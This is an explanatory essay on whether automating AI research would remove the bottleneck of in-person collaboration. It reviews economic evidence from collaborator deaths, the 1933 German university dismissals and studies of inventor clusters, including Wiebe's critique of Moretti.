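# Does automating AI research remove the in-person collaboration bottleneck on discovery?

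## What is the in-person bottleneck, and why might automated AI research escape it?

The in-person bottleneck is the idea that discovery can go only as fast as researchers can meet, work side by side and learn from one another, however many researchers there are. Economists have used it to explain why inventive firms still cluster in expensive places such as Silicon Valley, long after email made it easy to work at a distance. The idea also matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence, because AI systems do not commute or share an office. If they take over research, the bottleneck might disappear, depending on what it consists of.

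Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of improving AI, from choosing ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results. The leading AI companies already use their best models to help build the next ones, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI has announced that it wants a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Lermen (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

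People care about these dates because an intelligence explosion might follow, in which AI progress accelerates as better AI systems do the research that produces still better ones. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist who in the mid-1960s imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces the passage.

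How fast such a loop would run depends on what slows research down today. Software that multiplies researchers would fix a shortage of researchers, but if contact between them is scarce, ten times as many may bring much less than ten times the progress, unless the new ones can do without contact. Experts at the July 2025 workshop behind *When AI Builds AI* disagreed about whether AI progress would speed up or level off, and Toner and colleagues link the disagreement to different assumptions about how AI research works. One such assumption, which forecasters seldom state, concerns how much research depends on contact.

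### What contact does for researchers

Tacit knowledge is know-how that someone can use but has not written down, and perhaps cannot. An experienced engineer's sense of which failed training run is worth repairing is usually tacit. Codified knowledge, such as a published method for training a language model, is recorded in text, code, data or diagrams that others can use without meeting the author. In *The Economic Geography of the Internet Age*, Leamer and Storper (2001) argued that messages that can't be codified require understanding and trust, which have historically come from meeting face to face. The internet, they argued, carries "conversations" but not "handshakes". They wrote before video calls were routine, so their claim needs newer evidence.

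Knowledge also reaches people outside the team that produced it. A knowledge spillover occurs when one researcher benefits from another's knowledge without anyone paying for it. Since Alfred Marshall a century ago, economists have cited spillovers as one reason clusters form. A cluster is a city or region where many researchers or inventors work in the same field.

*Buzz* (Storper and Venables, 2004) lists four features of face-to-face contact: it communicates efficiently, helps solve incentive problems, helps people socialise and learn, and motivates them. If we add the search for collaborators and separate teaching beginners from exchange between equals, contact may do five jobs: finding partners, passing on tacit knowledge, forming ideas together, building trust and motivation, and training newcomers.

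An invented project shows where each of them becomes relevant. An engineer at an AI laboratory suspects that language models waste computing power because their training text is in a poor order. She needs a statistician to help her find a better one.

*Finding partners.* The right statistician works two floors above her, but neither knows what the other does. This is common even among researchers who work near each other. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned researchers at Harvard Medical School to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work. Attending the same session raised a pair's chance of applying together for a grant by 75%. The absolute increase was small, from 0.16% to 0.28% of pairs according to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary. A low starting rate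 is expected, since any two scientists picked from a large medical school are unlikely to team up.

*Passing on tacit knowledge.* The statistician has watched hundreds of training runs and can tell from the shape of an error curve when a run is about to collapse, but he has never written down how. The engineer learns to do the same by sitting next to him for a few weeks and watching which runs he stops.

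*Forming ideas together.* At this point neither of them has the idea that will eventually work, only hunches that they try out on each other in half-sentences at a whiteboard. This differs from passing on tacit knowledge because there is nothing yet to pass on. Storper and Venables argue that face-to-face contact matters most when information is imperfect, changes rapidly and is hard to codify, which describes the early weeks of a project fairly well.

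*Building trust and motivation.* Two months of experiments fail. The statistician is giving his time to something his manager never asked for, and the engineer finds that her own bug ruined half the results. She has to tell him, and he has to trust that she would tell him about a mistake like that. Either of them could also quietly do less work, and knowing each other eases this sort of incentive problem.

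*Training newcomers.* When a recent graduate joins, the engineer reviews the graduate's code line by line and explains the reason for each change, which leaves her less time for her own work. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, found this tradeoff among software engineers at a large online retailer. Those who sat near their teammates got more comments on their code, while the experienced engineers, who give most of the comments, wrote less code of their own.

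A substitute for one of these jobs may not work for another. The engineer might have found the statistician through a good staff directory, but she would not have learned from it how to read an error curve.

### The argument for escape

The case that automation removes the bottleneck has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Contact limits human discovery, because researchers depend on it for some or all of the five jobs.
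2. AI researchers can copy what they know, the tacit part included, and need no meetings.
3. So automating research lifts the limit.

The boldest version is an essay on the future of companies, *What fully automated firms will look like*, whose author developed it with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It assumes AI systems that can do basically anything a human can. A company could copy the equivalent of its best engineer a million times, with "skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact", and it could copy whole teams whose members are known to work well together. Copies could learn different things and then merge what they had learned. They could also exchange their internal representations directly, where people have to put things into words, and the essay predicts almost no miscommunication as a result. It argues that gathering talent in cities and top firms pays off because knowledge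 flows slightly better between smart people there, and that knowledge would flow far better between AI systems everywhere. The author is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

In the invented project, the engineer's copy would already know what the statistician knows, and the graduate would arrive fully trained without taking up colleagues' time. Nobody would need to wonder whether a colleague was slacking, since the essay's author expects copies to share the firm's aims. The author concedes in a footnote, however, that shareholders would find it harder to supervise managers who know so much more than they do.

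More cautious writers accept part of the copying premise. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, for the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that new AI researchers can begin with identical weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and identical working context. They can share code and experiment logs without years of education. He thinks switching from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work at once, but he does not think it removes the limit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe another way knowledge could spread. AI can codify local knowledge that was previously tacit, so others can use it without the person who held it being present.

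The argument depends on the premise that copying does everything in-person contact does. That premise could be false if the relevant know-how never gets into the AI system, and so can't be copied. It could also be false if some of the five jobs don't consist of passing on knowledge, such as arriving at an idea that neither the statistician nor the engineer had.

### The argument that forecasts overstate the speedup

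Critics of the explosion forecasts start from the same dependence on other people and draw the opposite conclusion.

1. Researchers owe much of their productivity to networks, meaning who knows whom, who checks whose work, and how the pieces come together.
2. Forecasters count researchers, or hours of research labour, and leave the networks out.
3. Automation multiplies the researchers without supplying networks good enough to keep them all productive.
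4. So the forecasts overstate the speedup.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, gave an early form of the first premise in 2017. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he placed most human intelligence outside the brain, in civilisation, and described individual brains as modules in that larger system. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social arrangements rather than upgrades to individual minds. In their account, language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's life. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from societies of humans and AI agents,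 in which an agent can split into copies, hand out subtasks and recombine the results. Their account supports the claim that networks matter, but gives rather less support to the claim that AI researchers will lack them.

Some forecasts estimate the effect of automated research from the number of researchers it would add. *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2* describes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of up to 100 million "human-equivalent" researchers and a decade's progress in a single year. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) presented five researchers from leading AI companies with a scenario in which each employee becomes 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much cognitive labour. The researchers guessed that progress might go 2 to 20 times faster. Their estimates were far below 900 mainly because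 experiments take computing power and time to run, and they said little about contact between researchers. The one interviewee who discussed communication at length thought automation would help, because human companies waste a lot of effort through poor communication and misaligned aims, which a company of AI workers might fix.

The models behind such forecasts have a similar gap. Trammell points out that two research teams doing identical work produce little more than one, because a second copy of a finding is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. But standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion at any scale. One recent model, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, includes an "innovation network", but it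 links sectors of research, not people. Epoch AI observes in an essay on star researchers that tests of AI research skill also tend to use small, isolated tasks, which involve little of the coordination that a large project needs.

This argument depends on the premise that automated researchers will lack networks to match their numbers. Showing that forecasters leave networks out is not enough, because a forecast fitted to the record of human research already includes the effect of human networks. If AI researchers coordinated better than people do, leaving networks out would make the forecast too low.

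Both arguments assume that in-person contact matters a great deal to human researchers, so strong evidence for that assumption favours neither side. Such evidence does make the question more important, because it means there is more to gain if AI researchers escape the limit and more missing from the forecasts if they do not.

### Collaboration and physical presence

Much of the evidence on human contact mixes up the effect of losing a collaborator with the effect of no longer sharing a building with one. A researcher who loses a collaborator also loses that person's knowledge, ideas and criticism, so this is evidence about collaboration. Evidence about physical presence comes from researchers who keep their collaborators but work farther apart.

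Both effects are hard to measure because people choose whom they work with and where. Productive researchers may move to lively places, which makes it look as if the places made them productive. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, which are outside events that change some people's circumstances almost at random.

Office closures in 2020 gave Emanuel and colleagues an unusually clean natural experiment on the effect of presence. Some of a retailer's engineering teams had sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. While the offices were open, engineers on the single-building teams received 23.9% more review comments per program. Once everyone worked from home, the difference in distance disappeared, and the single-building teams' lead of 1.92 comments per program shrank by 1.47, or about three quarters. Both kinds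 of team lived through the same pandemic, so comparing how each changed removes most of its other effects. All of the lost feedback came from teammates, even though they remained on the same team. Even the ten-minute walk reduced feedback as much as being several states away did. When a new hire worked elsewhere, comments also fell between colleagues who still sat together, probably because the whole team had moved its meetings online. However, the study measures comments on the retailer's software, which is quite different from scientific discovery.

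Meeting in person can also matter for people who have no joint project. Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, used smartphone locations to identify when workers from different Silicon Valley firms were in the same place at the same time, and compared this with how often the firms cited each other's patents. Firms arrange meetings with those they want to learn from, which would bias a simple comparison, so they predicted each pair's meetings from those of neighbouring firms in unrelated industries, whose workers cross paths mostly because of where the roads, homes and cafés are. They estimate that a quarter fewer meetings would lead to about 8% fewer citations. A citation is only a rough sign that knowledge has spread, but formal collaboration can't easily explain the result.

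The Harvard experiment falls somewhere between the two. Its scientists already worked in the same institution, but being nearby had not been enough to introduce them. The sessions that did introduce them combined a structured exchange of information with time in one room, so the experiment cannot show which element mattered.

Automating research should most easily remove the losses that come purely from distance, since a ten-minute walk has no direct counterpart in a data centre. AI researchers might still suffer from losing a colleague who knew different things or would have spotted a mistake. But these two kinds of loss are not always easy to separate, even in the evidence on presence. Emanuel and colleagues found that engineers who sat near their teammates asked more follow-up questions and sought feedback from a wider range of people, even though they could have typed the same questions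 from home.

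## What do researchers lose when a collaborator dies or is forced out?

If colleagues are valuable because they are nearby, a scientist's sudden death should hurt collaborators down the corridor more than those in another city. Economists have tested this using deaths among life scientists and inventors, and the expulsion of scientists from German universities in 1933.

### How a sudden loss shows cause

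Eminent scientists pick able partners, so comparing those partners with other scientists can't show what the eminent one contributes. Tracking a partner's output over time doesn't solve the problem, because collaborations often end when the ideas have run out, and output would then have fallen anyway. A sudden death ends a collaboration for a reason unrelated to how the research was going. Expulsion on racial or political grounds is similar, although a government that expels some scientists may also change how it funds the rest.

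Output drifts for other reasons too. People slow down as they age, funding rises and falls, and the number of journals grows. Economists remove these changes with a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one. Suppose the coauthors of a scientist who died went from 10 papers a year to 9, while similar scientists whose own eminent coauthors stayed alive went from 10 to 9.6. Both groups slowed down, but the bereaved group slowed by 0.6 papers more, so the estimated effect of the death is a loss of 0.6 papers a year, or about 6%. With T for the bereaved group and C for the comparison group:

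effect = (T after − T before) − (C after − C before)

The subtraction works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount had nobody died. No one can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in the years before the death. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) also tested their method by assigning random dates of death to the living stars in their comparison group. They found no fall in the output of those stars' coauthors after these dates, which makes it less likely that the method itself produces the losses.

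### How much output falls, and for how long

Azoulay and colleagues started with 10,349 elite life scientists, about one in twenty of the relevant workforce. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, while still active in research. Obituaries usually give the cause of death, so the researchers could exclude 136 deaths that colleagues might have anticipated. The remaining 112 stars died at 57 on average and had an average of 47 coauthors each. The researchers tracked 5,267 of these coauthors, all on the faculty of US medical schools, and matched 96% of them with similar scientists who had not lost a star coauthor.

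After the death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output, which gives more weight to papers in highly cited journals, fell by 8.2% compared with the matched scientists. Some of that fall was unavoidable because the joint papers had to stop, but the coauthors also produced about 5% less of their other work. The fall took three or four years to become statistically clear and showed no sign of reversing, so grief is an unlikely explanation. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the coauthors first used up the star's last insights, and may not have felt the full effect of the loss until they next applied for a grant.

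Most of these collaborations were dormant. The typical pair had published one paper together, and on average more than nine years had passed since they last published together. If the star had mainly supplied a missing skill to a current project, frequent and recent collaborators should have lost far more than the rest. They lost only slightly more, and the difference could have been due to chance.

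The German expulsions led to larger losses. A law of April 1933 let the Nazi government remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934 it had dismissed 13.6% of the country's university physicists, 13.1% of its chemists and 18.3% of its mathematicians. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) used university calendars to track everyone who taught these subjects at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. A physicist who stayed in Germany but lost a coauthor of average quality became about 13% less productive, and a chemist about 16.5%. Losing a better coauthor reduced productivity more. Mathematicians wrote too few joint papers for the same estimate.

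In Waldinger's data, only scientists who had written with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years suffered a measurable loss. This conflicts with the American finding that dormant ties mattered almost as much as active ones. The two studies differ in field, period and kind of loss, so the reason for the conflict is unclear.

The evidence on inventors is more mixed. In *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2026) studied 845 unexpected deaths of inventors in Germany, all aged 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor of the same gender and of similar age, patent record, technical field and employer size, then compared the two inventors' co-inventors over the eight years after the death. The bereaved co-inventors filed about 4% fewer patents, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), whose design the study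 follows, found a considerably larger loss among American inventors, and it was greatest for those who had worked with the deceased frequently.

The size of the loss also depends on the collaborator's age at death. In *Knowledge Transmission Across Ages* (2024), the fall in a surviving inventor's patenting lasted twelve years and was largest when the collaborator died between the ages of 30 and 44. The fall was smaller when the collaborator died in their twenties, perhaps because they had not yet learned enough to pass much on. It was also smaller when the collaborator died between 45 and 59.

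All these figures measure the effect of losing one collaborator, usually one of many, rather than the value of collaboration as a whole. Estimating a speedup for AI research from them requires further assumptions.

### Partners who think alike

In *Superstar Extinction*, the coauthors who worked on the same problems as the star lost the most output. Professional indexers tag every biomedical paper with subject keywords, and Azoulay and colleagues measured how many of a coauthor's keywords also appeared on the star's papers, excluding papers the two wrote together. Their coefficients imply that the quarter of coauthors with the most overlap lost about 17% of their output, compared with 6% or 7% for everyone else. The difference only just reaches conventional statistical significance.

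A coauthor's loss when a star dies apparently depends on how well the two knew each other. Azoulay and colleagues singled out "accidental" coauthors, who only ever appeared with the star when both were in the middle of a long author list. In the life sciences, that position usually goes to people who contributed a small part and may hardly have met. These coauthors had no net loss. If the harm came only from the end of the star's papers, which anyone in the field could read, they should have been harmed too. The comparison is rough, since accidental coauthors make up under 8% of the sample, but it suggests that reading the star's papers was a poor substitute for knowing the star.

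Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, offer a reason why both similar and dissimilar partners might be hard to lose. Let d be the distance between two scientists' expertise, from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). In their model, the survivor's loss is

loss(d) = a(1 − d)^α + b·d^β, with α and β both greater than 1.

The part weighted by a is the spillover of knowledge, mostly tacit, which passes most easily between people with the same background. The part weighted by b is complementary skill, which is worth most when the partner knows things the survivor doesn't. If a and b are both 1 and both exponents are 2, the loss is U-shaped, at 1 at either extreme and 0.5 halfway between them. If b is close to zero, the loss shrinks as distance grows. Si and Wang predicted a U-shape for the loss in number of papers. They predicted that the loss in high-quality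 work would shrink steadily with distance, because they think such work depends mostly on deep shared know-how.

The study covered 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, and 9,263 pairings of one of these scientists with a surviving coauthor. Coauthors counted as close if they published in journals that cite similar sets of other journals. After the death, the number of papers fell by 11.1% among close coauthors and by 13.5% among distant ones, relative to coauthors at middle distance, whose output barely changed. Close coauthors also published 10.6% fewer papers in the top 15% by citations, again relative to the middle group, while distant coauthors had no significant loss of such papers.

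The result for close partners agrees with the earlier American study, which measured closeness differently. But when Si and Wang used three other measures of distance, the extra loss among close coauthors mostly disappeared, while the fall in the number of papers by distant coauthors remained. They calculate that this would happen if the other measures put people in the wrong groups. That may be right, but the finding about quality still depends largely on their preferred measure. A formal test of the U-shape was also inconclusive (p = 0.16), so the data don't rule out a simple slope.

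### Does sharing a workplace make the loss worse?

About 12% of the coauthors in *Superstar Extinction* worked at the same institution as the star when the star died, and they lost no more than the others. The estimates imply a fall of about 5% for them and 9% for coauthors elsewhere, although the difference could easily be chance. This comparison matters more here than the overall fall of 8%. Every coauthor in the study lost a star, so the comparison holds that loss roughly fixed and varies only where the coauthor and the star worked. An 8% fall that was the same at any distance would be evidence that collaboration matters, but it wouldn't support the idea of an in-person bottleneck.

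The estimate calls for caution, partly because it is so imprecise that coauthors at the star's institution might have lost about 4% more than the rest. Azoulay and colleagues point out that it also combines several effects. A local coauthor loses the star's ideas and perhaps an ally in the competition for laboratory space, while the institution may compensate for the death. Working at the same institution is also a crude measure of contact, since two people at one medical school may rarely see each other, and a coauthor in another city may have previously spent years in the star's laboratory.

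Waldinger's evidence is stronger on this point because he observed whole departments, including people who had never written a paper with the dismissed scientists. Some departments lost several of their best members and others lost nobody. Waldinger found no sign that those who remained in the damaged departments fell behind their peers elsewhere, as they should have if researchers learn a great deal from the people around them. He then compared people only within the same specialism, so that a theoretical physicist's peers were the other theoretical physicists in the department, and still found no effect. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger 2012), the journal version, adds that even very high-quality scientists had no effect on the productivity of their local peers.

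Email can't explain this, because it didn't exist yet. But German scientists of the time wrote to each other constantly, and many of their collaborations crossed departments. Waldinger takes his result as a reason to doubt that easier communication is what made local colleagues less important.

Distance alone can't explain his coauthor result. The dismissed scientists' partners lost 13% or more even though the scientists were mostly still alive and some could have kept helping by letter, which may suggest that distance hurts. But many of the pairs had already worked in different cities, and writing papers with a Jewish exile was presumably difficult in Germany after 1933.

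Inventors at German companies appear to lose more when a collaborator at another site dies than when one at their own site does. Poege and colleagues compared the two using German employment records, in which an "establishment" is roughly a site. The death of a collaborator at the same establishment had no measurable effect on the survivor's patenting, while a death elsewhere reduced it by about 12% according to the paper's results section, or 8% according to its introduction. That loss was the same whether or not the dead inventor had ever worked at the survivor's organisation, so it wasn't limited to former coworkers.

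They favour the explanation that employers can make up for the loss of an internal colleague. Companies can hire a replacement, move someone from another project, or make sure there is a record of what the dead inventor knew. They can't do any of this for a collaborator at another firm. Losing a colleague at the same site substantially reduced patenting in companies that were poor at both hiring and sharing knowledge, but patenting rose in companies that were good at both. However, the death of a highly productive colleague hurt even when they worked at the same company.

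A finding that losing nearby colleagues had "no effect" can mean that they didn't matter, or that someone quickly made up for their loss. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for the American result. It is less of a problem for Waldinger's result, because most of the dismissed researchers' posts stayed empty for some time.

The average loss may also hide differences among coauthors at the same institution. Si and Wang found that, within this group, coauthors with distant expertise lost about 28% to 37% more than those at middle distance, the largest losses in the study. They suggest that survivors struggle to replace such a coauthor because a campus seldom has a second person with the right unusual expertise. Coauthors with close expertise had no clear extra loss, possibly because the death also freed up laboratory space, students and money that the two had been competing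 for. This evidence is suggestive at most. Three of Si and Wang's 56 subgroup comparisons were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce, though all three concerned the same-institution split.

Together, these studies suggest that collaborators matter a good deal to an established researcher, but that having them nearby adds little. Being nearby may still help researchers start a collaboration, which these studies don't test because every pair in them was already collaborating.

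### Gatekeepers, and what happens to the rest of the field

Another possible explanation for the coauthors' losses is that they no longer benefit from the star's influence. An eminent scientist may help coauthors win grants, get papers published and meet other researchers, and they would publish less without that help even if they had learned nothing from the star. If this explains the losses, the death moves money and journal space from one group to another, and discovery as a whole wouldn't necessarily suffer.

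*Superstar Extinction* found little evidence that coauthors suffered because they lost the star's patronage. Coauthors lost no more when the star had recently sat on a panel that awards grants for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. They lost more when the star had been heavily cited, but not when the star had been especially well funded. This fits a loss of ideas better than a loss of patronage. The tests don't cover every kind of favour, and Azoulay and colleagues say they can't rule out that stars had helped coauthors with journal editors.

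Stars might also keep other people out of their fields. Studying this requires looking beyond coauthors, as Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) did in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and defined a small subfield around each paper from the star's laboratory in the last five years of the star's life. Each subfield consisted of that paper and the related articles that the PubMed database suggests. PubMed's algorithm compares titles, abstracts and keywords, and does not use information about who cites or works with whom. For example, for a 1998 yeast paper by the biologist Ira Herskowitz, it returned 72 related articles, some by his collaborators and some by people he may never have met. The method produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a star, which they compared with 31,142 whose stars were still alive.

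Papers in these subfields by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had been writing only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose slightly, by 5%, though that figure is imprecise. The 20.7% drop is much larger than the 8% in the earlier study partly because it counts only papers in the subfield. A collaborator who moves to another topic after the death adds to the drop, even if they publish as much as ever.

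Outsiders also published about 38% more papers that ended up in the top 1% by citations, but no more in the bottom quarter. Most of these outsiders had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive. They addressed the subfield's central questions but drew on work from outside it, and were more likely to build on recent science.

The stars rarely kept outsiders away through direct control of funding or publication. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel and another three edited a journal. Outsiders arrived in greater numbers after the death of a more eminent star, and Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to deter them. The star's collaborators may have kept outsiders away more directly, through their influence over grants. In subfields where few or none of these collaborators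 had recently served on grant panels, outsiders published about 14% more after the death, but where more had served, there was no clear increase. This last comparison shows only a correlation, because stars were not randomly assigned well-placed collaborators.

The result weakens a step in the argument that researchers owe much of their productivity to networks. A star's network seems to raise its members' output, but it also appears to discourage outsiders, some of whom would have done excellent work. The total loss to collaborators therefore overstates the loss to discovery. Evidence from the life sciences suggests that a subfield that loses its leading figure ends up with about as much research as before, done by different people with different ideas. The benefit may depend on having outsiders from other fields who can take over, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against assuming the same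 pattern in areas with very small or very large teams, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

### Which jobs of contact the losses can measure

We learn most from these studies about how collaborators pass on tacit knowledge and form ideas together, but we can hardly separate the two. If a biologist publishes less of her own work after losing a coauthor, she may be missing know-how she used to borrow, or someone to argue with about what to try next. The best clue that some of the lost knowledge is replaceable comes from companies. Poege and colleagues rated each company by how often its patents built on earlier company patents by entirely different inventors. A high rating suggests that knowledge could spread there without a personal connection. After a death at a highly rated company, the surviving inventor produced more patents that drew on the company's own earlier work. Codified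 knowledge, or other employees who knew the same things, could apparently partly replace the person who died.

The evidence on finding partners is thin. Coauthors of the best-connected American stars lost slightly more than coauthors of other stars, but the difference was not significant. Among the German inventors, losing an outside collaborator did more damage when that person had a large network the survivor couldn't otherwise reach. These designs can't detect a partnership that never began. The Harvard experiment that introduced scientists to one another could, so it is a better guide to how researchers find partners.

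Trust and motivation barely appear in these studies. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell found that frequent collaborators lose the most. This is equally consistent with two people learning over the years to rely on each other and with frequent collaborators sharing more knowledge. Separating these explanations would require a measure of trust, which patent and publication records don't contain.

Location may matter for training newcomers, which most of these studies deliberately leave out. The American study of coauthors covers faculty members, only about 8% of whom had trained under the star. Si and Wang dropped anyone who had never published without the star, to exclude graduate students. Another version of Waldinger's work, also called *Peer Effects in Science*, covers students, using the same dismissals. The quality of the local faculty had a large effect on how PhD students turned out but none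 on professors' productivity. The paper's explanation is that professors already have a network outside the university, while students depend on whoever is in the department.

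## Do inventors produce more in large clusters?

The studies of deaths and dismissals looked at pairs of researchers who already worked together. Most people in a cluster never work together, but knowledge may still spread between them through competitors, former colleagues and friends of friends. If so, an inventor should produce more when more people nearby work in the same field.

Inventors in large clusters file more patents, but not necessarily because they learn from each other. Suppose a chip designer in Silicon Valley files twice as many patents as one in Cleveland. She may be picking up ideas from the thousands of chip designers around her. Or she may be a better designer who moved to California because ambitious chip designers do, and would have filed as many patents in Cleveland. Economists call this sorting. Silicon Valley may also offer advantages that don't come from other designers,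 such as a subsidy for chip research or investors who understand semiconductors. If sorting and local advantages explained the whole difference, the higher patent counts in large clusters would not be evidence of an in-person bottleneck that automating research could remove.

### Moretti's case for clusters

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) is the best-known attempt to separate these explanations. Moretti followed 109,846 inventors through US patents filed from 1971 to 2007. He defined a cluster as one research field in one city, and its size depends on how many other inventors filed patents there that year. The ten largest clusters in each field contain 77% of the country's inventors in semiconductors, 69% in computer science, and 59% in biology.

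His main equation is roughly

log(patents) = α × log(cluster size) + controls

where α is the elasticity of patenting to cluster size. The controls include a separate constant for each inventor, so the equation compares the same person in years when her cluster was larger and years when it was smaller. This removes lasting differences in ability. Other constants, one for every city in every year, remove anything that helped all of a city's inventors at once. Moretti estimated α at 0.0676, which means that an inventor in a cluster twice as large would file about 5% more patents.

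The controls don't rule out every other explanation. An inventor might move to a large cluster just as her career takes off, in which case her patents would have risen wherever she lived. A city might also subsidise a single field, which would both attract inventors and pay for more patents.

To check whether inventors moved when their patenting was already rising, Moretti tracked them before and after they changed cities. He reported that their patenting rose only after the move. To check whether local subsidies explained the result, he used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes cluster size for reasons unrelated to local conditions. His was based on changes in the number of inventors in other cities. If companies with laboratories in Austin are hiring semiconductor inventors everywhere else, they are probably hiring them in Austin too, regardless of Austin's subsidies.

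Kodak employed many of the inventors in Rochester, New York, until digital photography destroyed the market for film. Kodak's decline had little to do with how well the city's other inventors were working. Moretti found that Rochester inventors who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography became 20.6% less productive relative to inventors in other cities between 1996 and 2007.

That fall is too large for the elasticity to explain. With an elasticity of 0.0676, losing half a cluster should reduce the remaining inventors' output by about 5%. A 20.6% fall would require the cluster to lose about 97% of its inventors, and Rochester lost far fewer. Kodak's collapse presumably hurt other inventors in other ways too, perhaps by removing a customer for their work or driving investors away. The case is good evidence that inventors produce less when their city's main high-tech employer fails, but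 weaker evidence that having fewer people to learn from reduces their output.

Moretti also calculated that spreading the inventors in each field evenly across the country would cut the number of US patents by about 11%. For example, if two cities had 900 and 100 inventors in the same field, moving 400 from the larger city to the smaller one would make inventors in the smaller city more productive and those in the larger city less productive. Because most inventors started in the larger city, total patenting would fall, by about 2.5% if the elasticity is 0.0676. Real clusters are much more unequal in size than these two cities, so the national loss is larger.

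### Wiebe's corrections

In July 2026, the journal that published Moretti's article printed a critical comment on it (American Economic Review, 2026). In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors: Comment*, Wiebe (2026) found that neither of Moretti's two checks supports a causal effect after Wiebe's corrections. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that relied on Moretti's article in its housing policy work, had originally hired Wiebe to do a small extension of the article.

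Moretti's study of movers did not use the change in cluster size that comes from moving. If larger clusters make inventors more productive, inventors who move to much larger clusters should gain more than those who move to slightly larger ones, and those who move to smaller clusters should become less productive. Wiebe calculated the change for each inventor, as her average cluster size in the five years after the move minus the average in the five years before, and found no such effect.

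A coding error invalidated Moretti's instrument. He needed the yearly change in each city's figure, but he had not sorted the data by city, so his program subtracted one city's figure from another's. When Wiebe calculated the changes within cities, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

An insignificant estimate can mean that there is no effect or that the data are too poor to find one. Wiebe warns that misclassified moves could explain the result for movers. Patent records don't track people directly, and the appendix to his comment describes several possible errors. For example, the dataset gives Fremont, California, three area codes, so an inventor who never left Fremont might appear to move back and forth. Moretti's code also strips suffixes from names, so it treats Paul H. Hamisch, Jr. and Paul H. Hamisch, Sr. as one person. Moves that never happened can't change anyone's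 productivity, so including them pushes the estimated average effect towards zero.

Another of Moretti's checks compared an inventor's patents with the size of her cluster in earlier and later years. He described the sample as inventors observed in 11 consecutive years, but his code included people with gaps in their records. When Wiebe removed them, the sample fell from 56,887 observations to 6,326. The estimates stayed about the same size, but with so little data they were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

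Moretti reported that inventors in larger clusters also produce better patents, measured by how often later patents cite them. This result depended on how he handled patents with no citations. The logarithm of zero doesn't exist, so his code added 0.00001 before taking logs, which in effect treated going from no citations to one as an improvement of about 40,000%. Using a method that doesn't need this adjustment, Wiebe found that a 10% larger cluster is associated with about 0.8% fewer citations per patent. He suggests that companies in large clusters may file more low-quality patents for use in lawsuits. Another measure of quality, based on how closely a patent's text resembles earlier and later patents, also falls with cluster size, but that result is no longer statistically significant when he adds the full set of controls.

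Inventors in large clusters may write weaker patents on average and still contribute more in total. When Wiebe counted an inventor's total citations, which combine the quantity and quality of patents, the elasticity for the top tenth of inventors was still positive at 0.08, compared with 0.12 for the number of patents in the same kind of model.

Moretti's main estimate covers only the most prolific tenth of inventors. Among the other 90%, Wiebe found that larger clusters are associated with slightly fewer patents, with an elasticity of −0.035. He suggests that less productive inventors get crowded out. He also corrected an error that had made the benefit for prolific inventors look the same in clusters of every size. The corrected elasticity is about 0.02 in the smallest quarter of clusters and 0.14 in the largest.

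If cluster size really causes the difference, these corrections make clustering look more valuable to the country. Spreading prolific inventors evenly would then cut their patents by 24%, or by 35% if the clusters are grouped another way. Including all inventors and weighting patents by citations reduces the loss to 12%, close to Moretti's original 11%.

### What survives the comment

The correlation between cluster size and inventors' output remains in a version of the data that Wiebe could reproduce, with an elasticity of 0.0588, slightly below Moretti's figure. The Kodak case is not among the ten problems that Wiebe lists in his post *Moretti replication published in AER*, though it concerns only one city. He advises readers not to "update too much on this paper", which seems right in both directions, since the failure to prove that clusters help doesn't show that they have no benefit.

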